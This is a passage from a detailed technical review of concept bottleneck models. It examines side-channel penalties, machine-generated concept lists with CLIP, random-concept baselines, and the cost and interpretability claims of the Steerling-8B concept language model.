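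Models trained for accuracy alone had low scores, which means the side channel often determined the answer. The penalty raised scores a lot and let users choose how much accuracy to give up. But the curves show the best results from many runs, and an engineer who needs a score of 95% would still have to search for a suitable β.

Part of the improvement may come from how bottleneck mode replaces the side channel with a constant. In models trained with the penalty, that constant was learned. In most of the other models, it was the average of the side channel's values over the training images. The final predictor may never have received anything like that average, so some of the changed answers may reflect an unfamiliar input rather than reliance on the side channel.

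One comparison suggests that the penalty can reduce accuracy very little. With a linear final layer, the most accurate model trained with the penalty was right 84.75% of the time, compared with 84.94% without it. Many of the largest weights for predicting "young" belonged to unnamed side-channel units when there was no penalty, but to concepts such as "gray hair" when there was. The penalty also made corrections more effective, since the models relied more on the concepts.

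*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a simpler method, which is to switch the side channel off at random during training. This trains the final predictor to work from the concepts alone, and users can leave the side channel off afterwards. In Debot and Marra's tests on the faces, a version of this method raised SIS less than their penalty did, probably because it rewards good predictions without the side channel but doesn't penalize changes the side channel makes to them.

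Even a large β doesn't guarantee that the side channel has no influence on the prediction for a particular image, but bottleneck mode does. A hospital could run both modes on every scan and ask a doctor to look at the cases where they disagree.

### Accurate or interpretable, but not both

The penalty worked differently on MNIST-Addition, where the model sees two handwritten digits and must add them. The concepts are the identities of the two digits, so they determine the sum and a side channel should be unnecessary. Models trained for accuracy alone still used the side channel. When trained with the penalty, models whose final predictor was a neural network, including concept embedding models, reached high accuracy while hardly relying on it.

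Models with a more readable final predictor, such as a linear layer or a set of logical rules, were either very accurate but entirely dependent on the side channel, or independent of it but very inaccurate. Debot and Marra explain that, besides supplying missing information, a side channel can perform calculations that are too complex for the final predictor, as the vectors did in the exclusive-or task.

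The linear layer fails because no set of weights gives the right output for every pair of digits. Each possible sum has its own yes-or-no output, which is "yes" if a weight for the first digit, a_i, plus a weight for the second, b_j, exceeds a threshold. For the sum 5, both a₁ + b₄ and a₂ + b₃ must exceed the threshold, while a₁ + b₃ and a₂ + b₄ must not. But the first two totals add up to the same number as the last two, so the four conditions cannot all hold.

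This result depends on the yes-or-no outputs. If the output were instead the sum with the highest score, a linear layer could solve the task by giving each candidate sum s the score 2s(i + j) − s², which is highest when s = i + j. Changing the output rule would therefore remove this model's need for a side channel without making the model less readable.

The failure was also avoidable for one of the rule-based models. In bottleneck mode, this model can apply all its rules at once, so it could represent "the sum is 5" with one rule for each pair of digits that adds up to 5, but training didn't find such rules. When Debot and Marra supplied rules from a decision tree they had fitted to the true concepts, the model became almost perfectly accurate and hardly used its side channel.

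## Does a machine-generated concept list restore flexibility?

A developer who doesn't want a side channel can keep the strict bottleneck and change the list of concepts. With hand-labelled concepts, every new task needs a new list and another round of labelling. Since 2022, researchers have increasingly used other AI models to write the list and do the labelling.

### Scoring concepts with an image-text model

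These methods rely on an image-text model such as CLIP, which was trained on images and their captions. CLIP turns each image or phrase into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. Its training makes the embeddings of an image and a phrase point in similar directions when the phrase fits the image. A concept's value can therefore be the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and that of a phrase such as "striped wing", which removes the need for hand labeling.

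The post-hoc concept bottleneck (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) leaves the image-text model unchanged and trains only a linear layer that predicts the answer from the similarities. It can take its concepts from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday terms. Label-free concept bottlenecks (Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) get their concepts by prompting the language model GPT-3 about each class. This method then trains a separate image network to reproduce CLIP's similarities, so the finished model can run without CLIP (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025, *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*). LaBo, another method from 2023, also uses concepts from a language model but works directly with CLIP's similarities.

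*Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares several such methods on eleven image datasets, using the same CLIP image network for all of them. The baseline is a direct classifier, a linear layer that predicts the class from the CLIP embedding without any concepts. The table gives percentage accuracy on four of the datasets and the average over all eleven. VLG-CBM, from 2024, uses an object detector to check whether each concept is visible. The last column shows the paper's proposed method.

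| Dataset | Direct classifier | LaBo | Label-free | VLG-CBM | Partially shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 67.4 | 66.8 | 58.6 | 68.0 | 70.1 |
| Aircraft | 42.5 | 40.3 | 36.2 | 45.6 | 47.0 |
| Skin lesions | 79.8 | 77.1 | 70.2 | 79.8 | 83.4 |
| ImageNet | 72.6 | 72.1 | 67.5 | 65.7 | 74.0 |
| Average of all eleven | 76.3 | 75.1 | 72.2 | 75.8 | 78.4 |

LaBo lost about one point on average and the label-free method about four, though it lost nearly ten on skin lesions. The baseline is modest because nobody fine-tuned the image network for the task.

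The method from Zhao and colleagues beat the direct classifier on all eleven datasets. Its concept layer and final layer are both linear, so together they form one linear classifier on the embedding, which the baseline could also have learned. The advantage must therefore come from its training. Another CLIP model supplied the concept labels, and a concept counted as present only if the language model had listed it for the image's class. These labels gave the network extra information about the class.

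Zhong, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models*, also report beating a direct classifier. Their training raises the scores of the concepts associated with an image's class. With either method, a high score for "striped wing" may come to mean little more than that the bird belongs to a species listed as having striped wings. Majority voting caused the same problem in the CUB labels.

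### Random phrases can do almost as well

A bottleneck can be accurate even when its concepts have nothing to do with the task. Suppose an embedding consists of two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and the direct classifier scores a species as 2z₁ − z₂. The phrases "parliament" and "teapot" happen to have the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), so, leaving aside the rescaling in a cosine, their values are z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂. A final layer can combine them with weights of 0.5 and 1.5:

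0.5 · (z₁ + z₂) + 1.5 · (z₁ − z₂) = 2z₁ − z₂.

This is exactly the original score, although the picture shows neither a parliament nor a teapot.

The same trick works with an embedding z of d numbers and any d concept directions, as long as none is a weighted sum of the others. Directions chosen at random almost always meet this condition. If the direct classifier computes Wz and the concept values are Cz, a final layer with weights WC⁻¹ gives WC⁻¹Cz = Wz. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) states a related proposition that if a linear classifier can separate the classes using the embedding, one can very probably also separate them using random concept values, provided the number of values is proportional to d.

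In the experiments, each random concept was a phrase of one to five random dictionary words, and each embedding had 512 numbers. On the ten classes of CIFAR-10, accuracy was 63% with 8 random phrases, 90% with 64 and 93% with 512, compared with 95% for the direct classifier. The 512 phrases may have fallen short because their embeddings are more alike than truly random directions would be.

| Dataset | Number of concepts | Direct classifier | Random phrases | LaBo's concepts |
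|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60 | 94.6% | 89.2% | 90.9% |
| Human actions | 202 | 95.0% | 79.2% | 84.6% |
| Birds (CUB) | 400 | 71.7% | 52.2% | 65.1% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 73.0% | 72.8% | 72.9% |

Sensible concepts and random phrases gave almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, where there were more concepts than dimensions. On the bird dataset, sensible concepts raised accuracy by 13 points over random phrases. Some of that gain may come from selection, since LaBo picks phrases that help to tell the classes apart and the random phrases were not chosen that way. A model with a long list of sensible concepts may still use them sensibly, but its accuracy doesn't show whether it does.

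*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) finds the same weakness in the label-free design, which also has two consecutive linear layers. On 100 ImageNet classes, linear bottlenecks were more than 85% accurate when their concepts were nonsense strings such as "hboxpfschan". They did equally well with vocabulary from a Wikipedia article on Roman law.

### Making the choice of concepts matter

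Tapli and colleagues suggest checking a concept list before training. For each image, they take the 100 concepts with the highest values and convert them to shares p that add up to 1. They compute the entropy, −Σ p · ln p, which is 4.61 if all 100 shares are equal and lower if a few concepts stand out. On the ImageNet classes, GPT-3's concepts scored 3.66, the Roman law terms 4.50 and the random strings 4.57. A score of 3.66 corresponds to 39 equally active concepts, and 4.57 to 96.

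The check separated the lists much less clearly on the birds, where the human-written CUB attributes scored 4.31 and the Roman law terms 4.49. The check measures how sharply the image-text model distinguishes between concepts, not how often the model is right about them. A list that described each class in different words would probably score well.

To keep the two linear layers from merging into one, Tapli and colleagues add a non-linear step to the concept predictor that replaces negative numbers with zero. With this step, the concept list makes a difference: using random strings as concepts lowered accuracy on the ImageNet classes by about 25 points, whereas it had hardly affected the linear version. But accuracy was still about 60%, down from about 85%, and guessing gives 1%, so meaningless concepts still carry plenty of information about the class.

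The non-linear step also reduces accuracy. To recover some of it, Tapli and colleagues use distillation, which trains the final layer to match the direct classifier's outputs as well as the correct labels. This raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.5% on the ImageNet classes, where the direct classifier reached 91.3%, and from 33.6% to 35.4% on the Places365 scenes, where the direct classifier reached 47.3%.

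The size of the gap depends heavily on which models are used. Replacing the image-text model SAIL with another, SigLIP, raised accuracy on the ImageNet classes from 85.6% to 90.1%. With the strongest image network, the bottleneck reached 96.1% and the direct classifier 96.6%. A smaller gap could mean that the concept values are more accurate, or only that they contain more information about the image. Distillation makes this harder to judge because it trains the final layer to use anything in the concept values that helps reproduce the direct classifier. Tapli and colleagues accept that models trained this way still need testing for leakage.

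### Fewer concepts per decision

Another remedy is to limit how many concepts affect each decision. Using fewer concepts makes the explanation shorter and easier to check, and makes it harder to rebuild the direct classifier. In 2024, Srivastava, Yan and Weng proposed measuring the average number of concepts used to predict each class, which they call the number of effective concepts. Developers usually reduce this number with a penalty that pushes weights in the final layer to zero.

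Using fewer concepts can lower accuracy. In tests by Wang and Paschke, a post-hoc bottleneck on CIFAR-10 was right 91.4% of the time with 57 concepts per class, 85.9% with 5, and 84.4% with 3.

The concept flow model limits how many concepts can affect each choice by arranging the classes in a tree, based on how similar their images are, and giving each branching point its own short list of concepts. A picture of a cat first goes to "animal" instead of "vehicle", then to "domesticated", and finally to "cat". Concepts assigned to the vehicle branch can't affect the choice between a cat and a dog. Random concepts would have to separate the classes at every branching point, so a tree with four branching points needs about four times as many random concepts as an ordinary bottleneck.

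Using 60 concepts and four branching points, the tree reached 91.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with sensible concepts and 76.5% with random phrases. An ordinary bottleneck reached 89.2% with random phrases, so the tree's accuracy depends much more on which concepts it uses. This dependence is weaker with a long list. On ImageNet, a tree with 1,000 concepts spread over five branching points reached 72.9% when they were sensible and 69.6% when they were random.

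Wang and Paschke report that the tree used 7 effective concepts per class on CIFAR-10, and that it was 90.6% accurate with 3 per class. The count of 7 looks too low. Every branching point separates at least two of the ten classes, so its concepts affect at least a fifth of the classes. Sixty concepts should therefore average at least 12 per class, unless many weights are close to zero. If the tree's counts are too low, its advantage over the post-hoc bottleneck at 3 or 5 concepts is smaller than it seems.

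A short explanation can also be wrong. For a picture of a weightlifter performing a clean and jerk, the tree's most active concepts included "child-sized cleaning tool". Wang and Paschke suspect that the word "clean" in the lift's name caused the error.

### How accurate are machine-made labels?

Debole and colleagues tested the labels separately from the lists. They gave three vision-language models the same expert-written concepts and compared their labels with the human ones. In the table, the first number is precision, the share of concepts marked as present that really are, and the second is recall, the share of concepts really present that the model marked. Both are averages over the concepts.

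| Dataset | CLIP | Grounding DINO | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 3D shapes | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.13 / 0.13 |
| Celebrity faces | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.69 / 0.67 |
| Birds (CUB) | 0.53 / 0.58 | 0.97 / 0.90 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The worst results came from the easiest images, which were computer-generated scenes with concepts such as red or round objects. Debole and colleagues suspect that these scenes are too unlike the models' training images. An engineer therefore can't judge the quality of machine-made labels by how easy the concepts are for a person.

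Bottlenecks trained on such labels often gave the right answer anyway. On the shapes, where the task was to detect a red pill, the label-free bottleneck had an F1 score of 0.96 for its answers but scored only 0.31 for its concepts, while a bottleneck trained on human labels scored 0.99 on both. On the birds, the label-free bottleneck nearly matched the other on answers (0.68 against 0.69) but scored much lower on concepts (0.25 against 0.91). Debole and colleagues describe the concept scores as areas under the ROC curve, a measure on which guessing gives 0.5. Many of the scores are far below 0.5, so they may come from a different measure, and only the comparison between models is safe.

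Machine-made labels did not always cause more leakage. Debole and colleagues scored leakage from 0 to 1 by how much better the predicted concepts reveal the answer than the true ones do. On the shapes, LaBo scored 0.81, the label-free bottleneck 0.64, and the bottleneck with human labels 0.18. On the birds, the bottleneck with human labels leaked most, but it scored only 0.10. The bird scores may be low because the true CUB concepts already identify every species, so the predicted ones can reveal little more. A bottleneck can also score close to zero because its concept values contain little useful information.

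### Right answers from the wrong concepts

Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, describe a flexibility-interpretability trade-off. By flexibility they mean a model's capacity to improve its predictions by departing from what its concepts mean. Their measure, also called Clarity, combines accuracy A, precision P and sparsity S, the share of concepts that are inactive for a given image:

Clarity = 3 / (1/A + 1/P + 1/S).

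Clarity is the harmonic mean of accuracy, sparsity and precision, so the lowest value affects it most. A model with an accuracy and a sparsity of 0.9 but a precision of 0.1 has a Clarity of 0.25, although the ordinary average is 0.63.

Panousis and Marcos gave every model the same 312 bird attributes, with human labels for each photograph, so their comparison tests the concept values, not the choice of list. Two of the models in the table use learned selection, in which the network switches each concept on or off depending on the image.

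| Model | Accuracy | Sparsity | Precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck, human labels | 61.7% | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Post-hoc | 55.5% | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Label-free | 74.1% | 0.90 | 0.0006 | 0.002 |
| Learned selection, CLIP's values | 76.4% | 0.96 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Learned selection, human labels | 77.5% | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.72 |

Panousis and Marcos give the standard bottleneck a Clarity of 0.63, which leaves out sparsity, although they include it for the post-hoc, label-free and learned-selection models. With sparsity included in the formula, their best method has only marginally higher Clarity than the standard bottleneck, though it is much more accurate.

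About a tenth of the attributes are present in a typical photograph, so the post-hoc bottleneck's precision of 0.11 is roughly what choosing concepts at random would give. The label-free bottleneck's precision is far below chance, which may be due to a mismatch in how the test identified active concepts, so that result is weak evidence.

The two models with learned selection make a better comparison, because they are almost equally accurate and sparse. The one using CLIP's values had about 14 active concepts per photograph, of which two or three were correct. The one using a concept predictor trained on human labels had about 11, of which nearly six were correct. Limiting the number of active concepts therefore doesn't ensure that the remaining ones are correct, although switching off more concepts within a model generally raised precision.

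Because the task loss trains the switches, a particular set of active concepts can identify a species whether or not the bird has those features. The most accurate of these classifiers named 83.2% of the birds correctly with a precision of 0.15. It used CLIP's values, even though CLIP could barely detect the attributes, scoring between 0.54 and 0.57 where 0.5 is guessing.

Panousis and Marcos also asked 50 people to look at pictures alongside each model's active concepts and judge whether the model had named the bird correctly. Average trust in a model correlated strongly with its Clarity (0.97) and with its precision alone (0.94), but not with its accuracy. These correlations rest on only eight models and concern how much people trusted the models, not how often those people judged correctly.

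### New tasks, but not always new concepts

Machine-generated lists restore the freedom to take on new tasks. Zhao and colleagues compared methods on datasets ranging from aircraft to satellite images, and none of the methods needed people to label concepts. A developer who wants to add the concept "curved bill" can write the phrase, compute its similarity to each image and retrain a small final layer, without relabelling any photographs.

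But the image-text model may not be able to recognise what a generated phrase describes. If the value for "curved bill" doesn't reflect the bill's shape, correcting it by hand may make the prediction worse, as happened with the automated lists in the robot benchmark.

Better labels can recover some of the lost meaning. In the bird test by Debole and colleagues, VLG-CBM, which gets its labels from the object detector Grounding DINO, scored 0.79 for its concepts, compared with 0.25 for the label-free bottleneck. But VLG-CBM's answers scored lower than the label-free bottleneck's, at 0.60 compared with 0.68.

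Machine-made labels are likely to be least reliable in some of the fields where human labels cost most. Wang and Paschke expect worse results on medical images, which differ from the web pictures that image-text models learn from. A hospital could ask radiologists to label a sample of scans, use those labels to measure the precision of the machine labels for each concept, and pay for more human labels only where the machine labels are poor.

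## What do concept constraints cost in language models?

Concept bottlenecks for text began with narrow tasks such as sorting news stories or reviews, where a short list of concepts is enough. One early method had GPT-4 label every text with its concepts and trained a linear layer on the labels. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) presents a cheaper labelling method that doesn't need GPT-4 and can handle classification datasets of over 500,000 texts. A classifier needs only the concepts that separate its classes, but a model that writes text needs a far broader list because it has to choose among tens of thousands of tokens at every position.

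In *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design*, Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) took a step towards generation by treating proteins as a language. They trained models with 24 million to 3 billion parameters to fill in missing parts of protein sequences, using a layer in which each neuron represents a named property. They report that these models matched ordinary protein models closely on later tasks and on perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the right answer. Changing a concept by hand altered the targeted property three times as much as baseline methods did. But proteins have an alphabet of only about 20 letters, so these results don't imply that concept constraints would affect performance as little on ordinary text.

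Two members of that team, Ismail and Julius Adebayo, later helped build the 8-billion-parameter model for general text. The company that developed it, Guide Labs, announced it in *Steerling-8B* (2026) in February, and Madsen and colleagues published the technical report in June. They claim that concepts add only a small, fixed cost as models grow. Guide Labs made the measurements itself, and it also offers the model as a product.

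### Labelling over a trillion tokens

No existing concept list was broad enough, so Madsen and colleagues built a system called Atlas to make one that was. They cut 6.6 million documents, including web pages, scientific papers and code, into 44 million chunks, most about 150 to 256 tokens long. Mistral Small 3.1, a language model with 24 billion parameters, tagged each chunk with short phrases for features such as its topic, purpose and tone. This produced about 14 million distinct tags.

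A clustering algorithm sorted the tags into 80,000 groups, so similar tags like "missing pet" and "missing dog" could be grouped together. The researchers discarded about 17,000 groups whose tags didn't fit together well. They used Mistral to name the rest, then merged near-duplicates, which left about 33,600 concepts. Another 126 labels for tone, demographic references and alignment came from fixed lists, bringing the total to 33,732. Only 8 of the labels concern alignment, so a safety researcher would still depend mostly on concepts that people happened to write about on the web.

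The researchers trained an annotator with 0.6 billion parameters and used it to label the whole training corpus, which was split into about 11 billion chunks. Labelling these 1.5 trillion tokens took about 1.8 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations, based on the usual estimate of two operations per parameter per token. That is roughly 2% of the 7.6 × 10²² operations used to train the language model.

Mistral then rated the labels from 1 to 5. The original tags averaged 3.62, and the annotator's labels averaged 2.94 on chunks it had not seen. A 3 means that the concept is moderately present. Madsen and colleagues count a 2 as a success, although it can mean only a passing mention. Mistral, the main judge of the labels, had also supplied the tags and the concept names. It is somewhat reassuring that people who rated small samples of the tags and concepts gave scores about 0.4 higher. But the ratings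 cover only the concepts that the annotator assigned, so they don't measure how many it missed.

The researchers also tested the concept names on people. Nine annotators saw only the words most strongly associated with each of 100 concepts. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses and judged the words incoherent in 17%. In a second round covering 34 concepts, annotators gave Mistral's names an average of 3.98 out of 5 for how well they fitted the words. Names written by other annotators averaged 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts averaged 2.72. Mistral's names were therefore at least as good as the ones people wrote from the same evidence. The test did not measure whether the concepts were applied to the right passages.

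### Splitting the hidden state

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It is trained to fill in hidden tokens, and it generates text by filling blocks of 64 hidden positions instead of writing strictly from left to right. Madsen and colleagues chose this design partly for interpretability. Because the model is trained on text with hidden tokens, they can hide an input token and measure its influence without giving the model an unfamiliar input.

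For each position, the network's last layer produces a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model passes h to a linear output layer, which computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. Steerling-8B first splits it into three parts:

h = k + u + r.

Each concept has its own vector. The known part k is the sum of the vectors for the labelled concepts, each multiplied by the concept's predicted probability. The part u is a similar sum over 101,196 unlabelled concepts, which the model learns on its own. The residual r is what remains.

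Because the output layer is linear, a token's score is the sum of separate contributions from the known concepts, the unlabelled concepts and the residual. If these contribute 3, 2 and 2 to the token "wing", its score is 7, and a user can trace the 3 back to individual known concepts. After the final stages of training, at most 32 known and 128 unlabelled concepts contribute at any position.

The three parts of this breakdown always add up to h because the residual is defined as h − k − u. Unless someone edits a concept, the output layer receives the same numbers it would have received without the split. One could split the hidden state of any ordinary language model in the same way, by picking an arbitrary vector, calling it a concept and putting everything else in the residual. Steerling-8B is therefore not a strict concept bottleneck. Its residual is a side channel as wide as the hidden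 state, and only training can make the predictions depend on the concepts.

Madsen and colleagues also argue that the module avoids superposition, the mixing of many features in the same neurons, because every concept has its own vector. But 134,928 vectors can't all be perpendicular in a space with 4,096 dimensions, so some must overlap. One of the paper's examples shows a related side effect. Subtracting the vector for "academic and commercial publishing" lowered the scores of publishing words but raised those of unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints". The researchers therefore suppress a concept by changing only the scores of tokens that the concept makes more likely.

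### Four losses and a temporary substitute

The training objective is

L = L_task + λ₁ · L_concept + λ₂ · L_rec + λ₃ · L_indep,

where L_task is the error on the hidden tokens. In the scaling experiments, all three λ weights were 1.

The concept loss has to work with imprecise labels. A label such as "Mediterranean cuisine" applies to a whole chunk and doesn't indicate which tokens express the concept. The model therefore combines its predictions k_t for the hidden tokens into one probability for the chunk:

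1 − Π_t (1 − k_t).

If three tokens have values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. A single token with a high value is enough to satisfy the label. Atlas records only the concepts it found, but the loss treats every other concept as absent, so it penalises the model for correctly recognising a concept the annotator missed.

The reconstruction loss, L_rec, trains the unlabelled concepts to reproduce the part of h that the true labelled concepts don't explain, which should shrink the residual. The independence loss, L_indep, penalises correlations between k and u so that the unlabelled concepts don't repeat the labelled ones. Training also sets values in the residual to zero at random, which discourages the model from relying on them.

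Predicted concepts are unreliable early in training, so Madsen and colleagues often replace them with the true labels, a technique called teacher forcing. This resembles Koh and colleagues' independent bottleneck, whose final predictor learned only from true concept values, but Madsen and colleagues phase out the substitution. They reduce its frequency from 100% to 50% over 1.2 trillion tokens of pretraining, then to zero over a second stage of 150 billion tokens, called mid-training.

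The researchers adopted teacher forcing partly to prevent leakage. When teacher forcing ends, the task loss can again push hidden information into the values of the labelled concepts, as in a joint bottleneck. The independence loss offers little protection, because it compares the labelled concepts with the unlabelled ones, not with their labels.

### Is the cost small and fixed?

To measure the cost, Madsen and colleagues trained ordinary left-to-right models and diffusion models, each with and without the concept module. The networks ranged from about 10 million to 5 billion parameters, not counting the module. For each of four compute budgets, the researchers trained several sizes and estimated the lowest achievable loss. They then fitted a power law,

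L = a · C^α,

where C is the number of operations used in training. A more negative α means that the loss falls faster as compute grows. A second formula estimated the irreducible loss, the level that would remain with unlimited parameters and data.

| Type of model | Compute budgets | Exponent α | Irreducible loss (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ | −0.060 | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
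| Left-to-right with concepts | 10¹⁹ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ | −0.070 | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ | −0.053 | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | 10¹⁹ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ | −0.072 | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

Two power laws with different exponents don't stay a fixed distance apart, although Madsen and colleagues describe the differences in the exponents as a small, fixed offset. With ten times as much compute, the loss falls by about 11% for the ordinary diffusion models and 15% for those with concepts. If the trend continued, the models with concepts would eventually reach a lower loss than the ordinary ones.

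The researchers don't predict this, and they give a plausible reason for the steeper curves. The concept module contains a vector for every concept regardless of the network's size, so it makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model but only about 5% in the 5-billion-parameter one. By the paper's formula for compute, it takes about two thirds of the operations in the smallest model and 4% in the largest. The smallest models therefore have a large disadvantage that larger ones gradually lose. This suggests that the disadvantage shrinks over the tested range, which would be better than a fixed one, but the exponents aren't enough to determine how large it is or where it levels off.

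The range of compute is also narrower than the paper's "three orders of magnitude". Compute grows by a factor of about 50 from the smallest budget to the largest, and by a factor of 17 or 31 within any one type of model. The models with concepts had larger budgets because the module made results at the lowest budget unreliable. Only two of the four budgets, 10¹⁹ and 3 × 10¹⁹, are the same for both versions, so the rest of the comparison depends on the fitted curves.

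The estimates of irreducible loss are even harder to accept. Adding the module lowers both estimates by about 0.7, but with unlimited data and parameters, adding concepts can't lower the best possible loss. The intervals are wide and overlap, so the most likely explanation is that the experiments were too small to estimate these values precisely.

Madsen and colleagues tested their curves by predicting the loss of Steerling-8B, which used about 250 times as much compute as their largest experiments. The formula with an irreducible loss predicted 2.61, and the actual loss was 2.72. The 0.11 difference means the model's probabilities for the correct tokens were about 10% lower than predicted, on a geometric average. That is fairly accurate for such a long extrapolation, although the 8B model had a different mix of training data.

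The simple power law predicted about 2.25, which was far too optimistic. This matters for the claim about cost because the exponents in the table come from that power law. The prediction of 2.61 is also puzzling because it is below 2.66, the estimated limit for ordinary diffusion models of any size. Taken literally, the two fits imply that an 8B model with concepts would beat an infinitely large model without them.

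Even an accurate prediction of Steerling-8B's loss would show only that models with concepts improve predictably. To measure how much the concept module worsens performance at this scale, the researchers would need a second 8B model with the same data and training but no concept module. Instead, they compare Steerling-8B with other developers' models. Pretraining took about 161,000 A100 GPU-hours, so a second model of that size would be expensive. Two smaller models, one with the module and one without, trained for equally long, would cost less and would still be more informative than a comparison of exponents.

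Even a twin of this kind wouldn't show what the researchers may have lost by training a diffusion model instead of a left-to-right one, a choice they made partly for interpretability. The comparison would only be between diffusion models with and without concepts.

### The cost of removing the residual

Madsen and colleagues also tested a stricter design in a network of about 1.5 billion parameters, removing the residual so that every prediction had to come from the labelled and unlabelled concepts. They found the loss of capability too large and kept the residual. The claim that concept constraints reduce capability only slightly therefore applies only to a model that can bypass its concepts.

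This is the most informative result about how much a real bottleneck reduces performance on general text. Even without the residual, the model could use 101,196 concepts with no prescribed meaning, and it still lost too much performance. A model restricted to the 33,732 labelled concepts would presumably have lost more.

Adding more unlabelled concepts may not solve the problem, since raising their number from three to five times the number of labelled concepts brought no measurable improvement in another test. The unlabelled concepts' vectors may be a tighter limit than their number. To save parameters, the researchers build all of these vectors from 256 basic directions, whereas the hidden state has 4,096 dimensions. They report that this did not reduce capability, but a residual can carry whatever the compressed vectors leave out.

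### Comparisons with other models

Guide Labs said in its release post that Steerling-8B performed within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data. Madsen and colleagues later compared it with six openly available models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. The table gives average scores in percent, before and after training the models to follow instructions. The two columns use different sets of tests.

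| Model | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | – |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Before instruction training, Steerling-8B scored 11% below the average of the other six models, close to the 10% the researchers report. But that average includes Llama 2 and DeepSeek, the two weakest of the six. LLaDA, the only other diffusion model, scored about 10 points higher than Steerling-8B. After instruction training, Steerling-8B scored 26% below the average of the others and 21 points below LLaDA. The researchers still call this competitive for the amount of compute.

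Neither gap measures how much the concepts lower performance, because the models also differ in compute and training data. Steerling-8B's pretraining data included only slightly more than 100 billion tokens of mathematics and code, and the model scored poorly in both. Mid-training, which used more of both and changed the training method in several ways, raised the average on a similar set of tests by 10 points, as much as the gap to LLaDA. Training data could easily account for a difference of that size. For the same reason, a good score relative to compute doesn't rule out that the concepts lowered it by several points.

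The small experiments are an uncertain guide to the full run, as one problem in pretraining showed. The researchers gradually hid more of the text, a schedule that had worked slightly better in their small tests. In the full run, the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, peaked about halfway through and then fell by roughly a quarter. They traced the decline to hiding too many tokens, and mid-training with a more even schedule reversed it. They had also based their choices about the concept module on small tests.

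### How much depends on the named concepts?

A forum comment headed *Steerling-8B* raises the more basic objection that a loss that aligns activations with labels could make the model appear interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The concepts do have an effect at the output layer, since deleting one changes each token's score by exactly that concept's contribution. The objection is more serious if those contributions are small or represent something other than the label.

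Madsen and colleagues measure the size of the contributions with a score they call concept contribution:

(|K| + |U|) / (|K| + |U| + |R|),

where K, U and R are the amounts that the known concepts, the unlabelled concepts and the residual add to a token's score. After mid-training, the average was 0.876. But U counts as much as K, although nobody has labelled those concepts in advance. If K is 1, U is 6 and R is 1, the score is 0.875 and the named concepts contribute only an eighth of the total.

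The absolute values can also hide contributions that cancel out. If K is 10, U is −10 and R is 1, concept contribution is 95%, but the token's final score is 1, the same as the residual's contribution. A separate, signed figure for the named concepts would be much more useful to someone who wants to know why the model chose a word.

The concept loss is meant to measure whether the model recognises the concepts. Steerling-8B's loss was 0.002, averaged over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of them absent from any given chunk. In the test of the annotator, each chunk had about eight labels. A predictor that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would also have a loss of about 0.002. If the validation text has a similar number of labels, this low loss is no evidence that the model recognises concepts well. Precision and recall for each concept would be more informative,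 although missing labels would make precision look worse than it is.

The researchers used a different test for the meaning of each concept's vector. They listed the tokens whose scores the vector raised most, and Mistral rated how well these matched the concept's name. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5, where 4 means that most of the tokens fit. No pretraining loss directly rewarded this match, so the rating is better evidence than the concept loss. It does not show whether the concept becomes active in the right passages.

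The claim that larger models become easier to understand is based on the scaling experiments, where all four measures, including the independence loss, improved with compute. The evidence is weakest for independence, because the loss measures the covariance between k and u, which depends on the size of their values as well as on how closely they are related. Halving every value in u would reduce the loss to a quarter without making k and u any more independent.

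The two formulas also give different predictions for independence. The one based on compute alone predicted an independence loss of 2.16 for Steerling-8B. The actual value after mid-training was 1.55, which Madsen and colleagues present as better than expected. The formula based on parameters and training tokens, which had fitted the small models more closely, predicted 0.62. By that standard, the model was much less disentangled than expected.

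In the last third of pretraining, the independence loss rose sharply and peaked at around 2.7. The researchers attribute this to the heavy hiding of tokens and the reduced use of true labels, which together made it harder to keep labelled and unlabelled concepts apart. Their small tests had not shown the problem. During mid-training they added a penalty on correlations between the residual and the labelled concepts, and the loss fell from 1.91 at the end of pretraining to 1.55. After instruction training it rose to 2.86, the highest value they report for any finished stage. The version that answers users' questions therefore separates the two groups of concepts least well, although its scores for concept contribution and matching tokens rose slightly.

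### Steering the model

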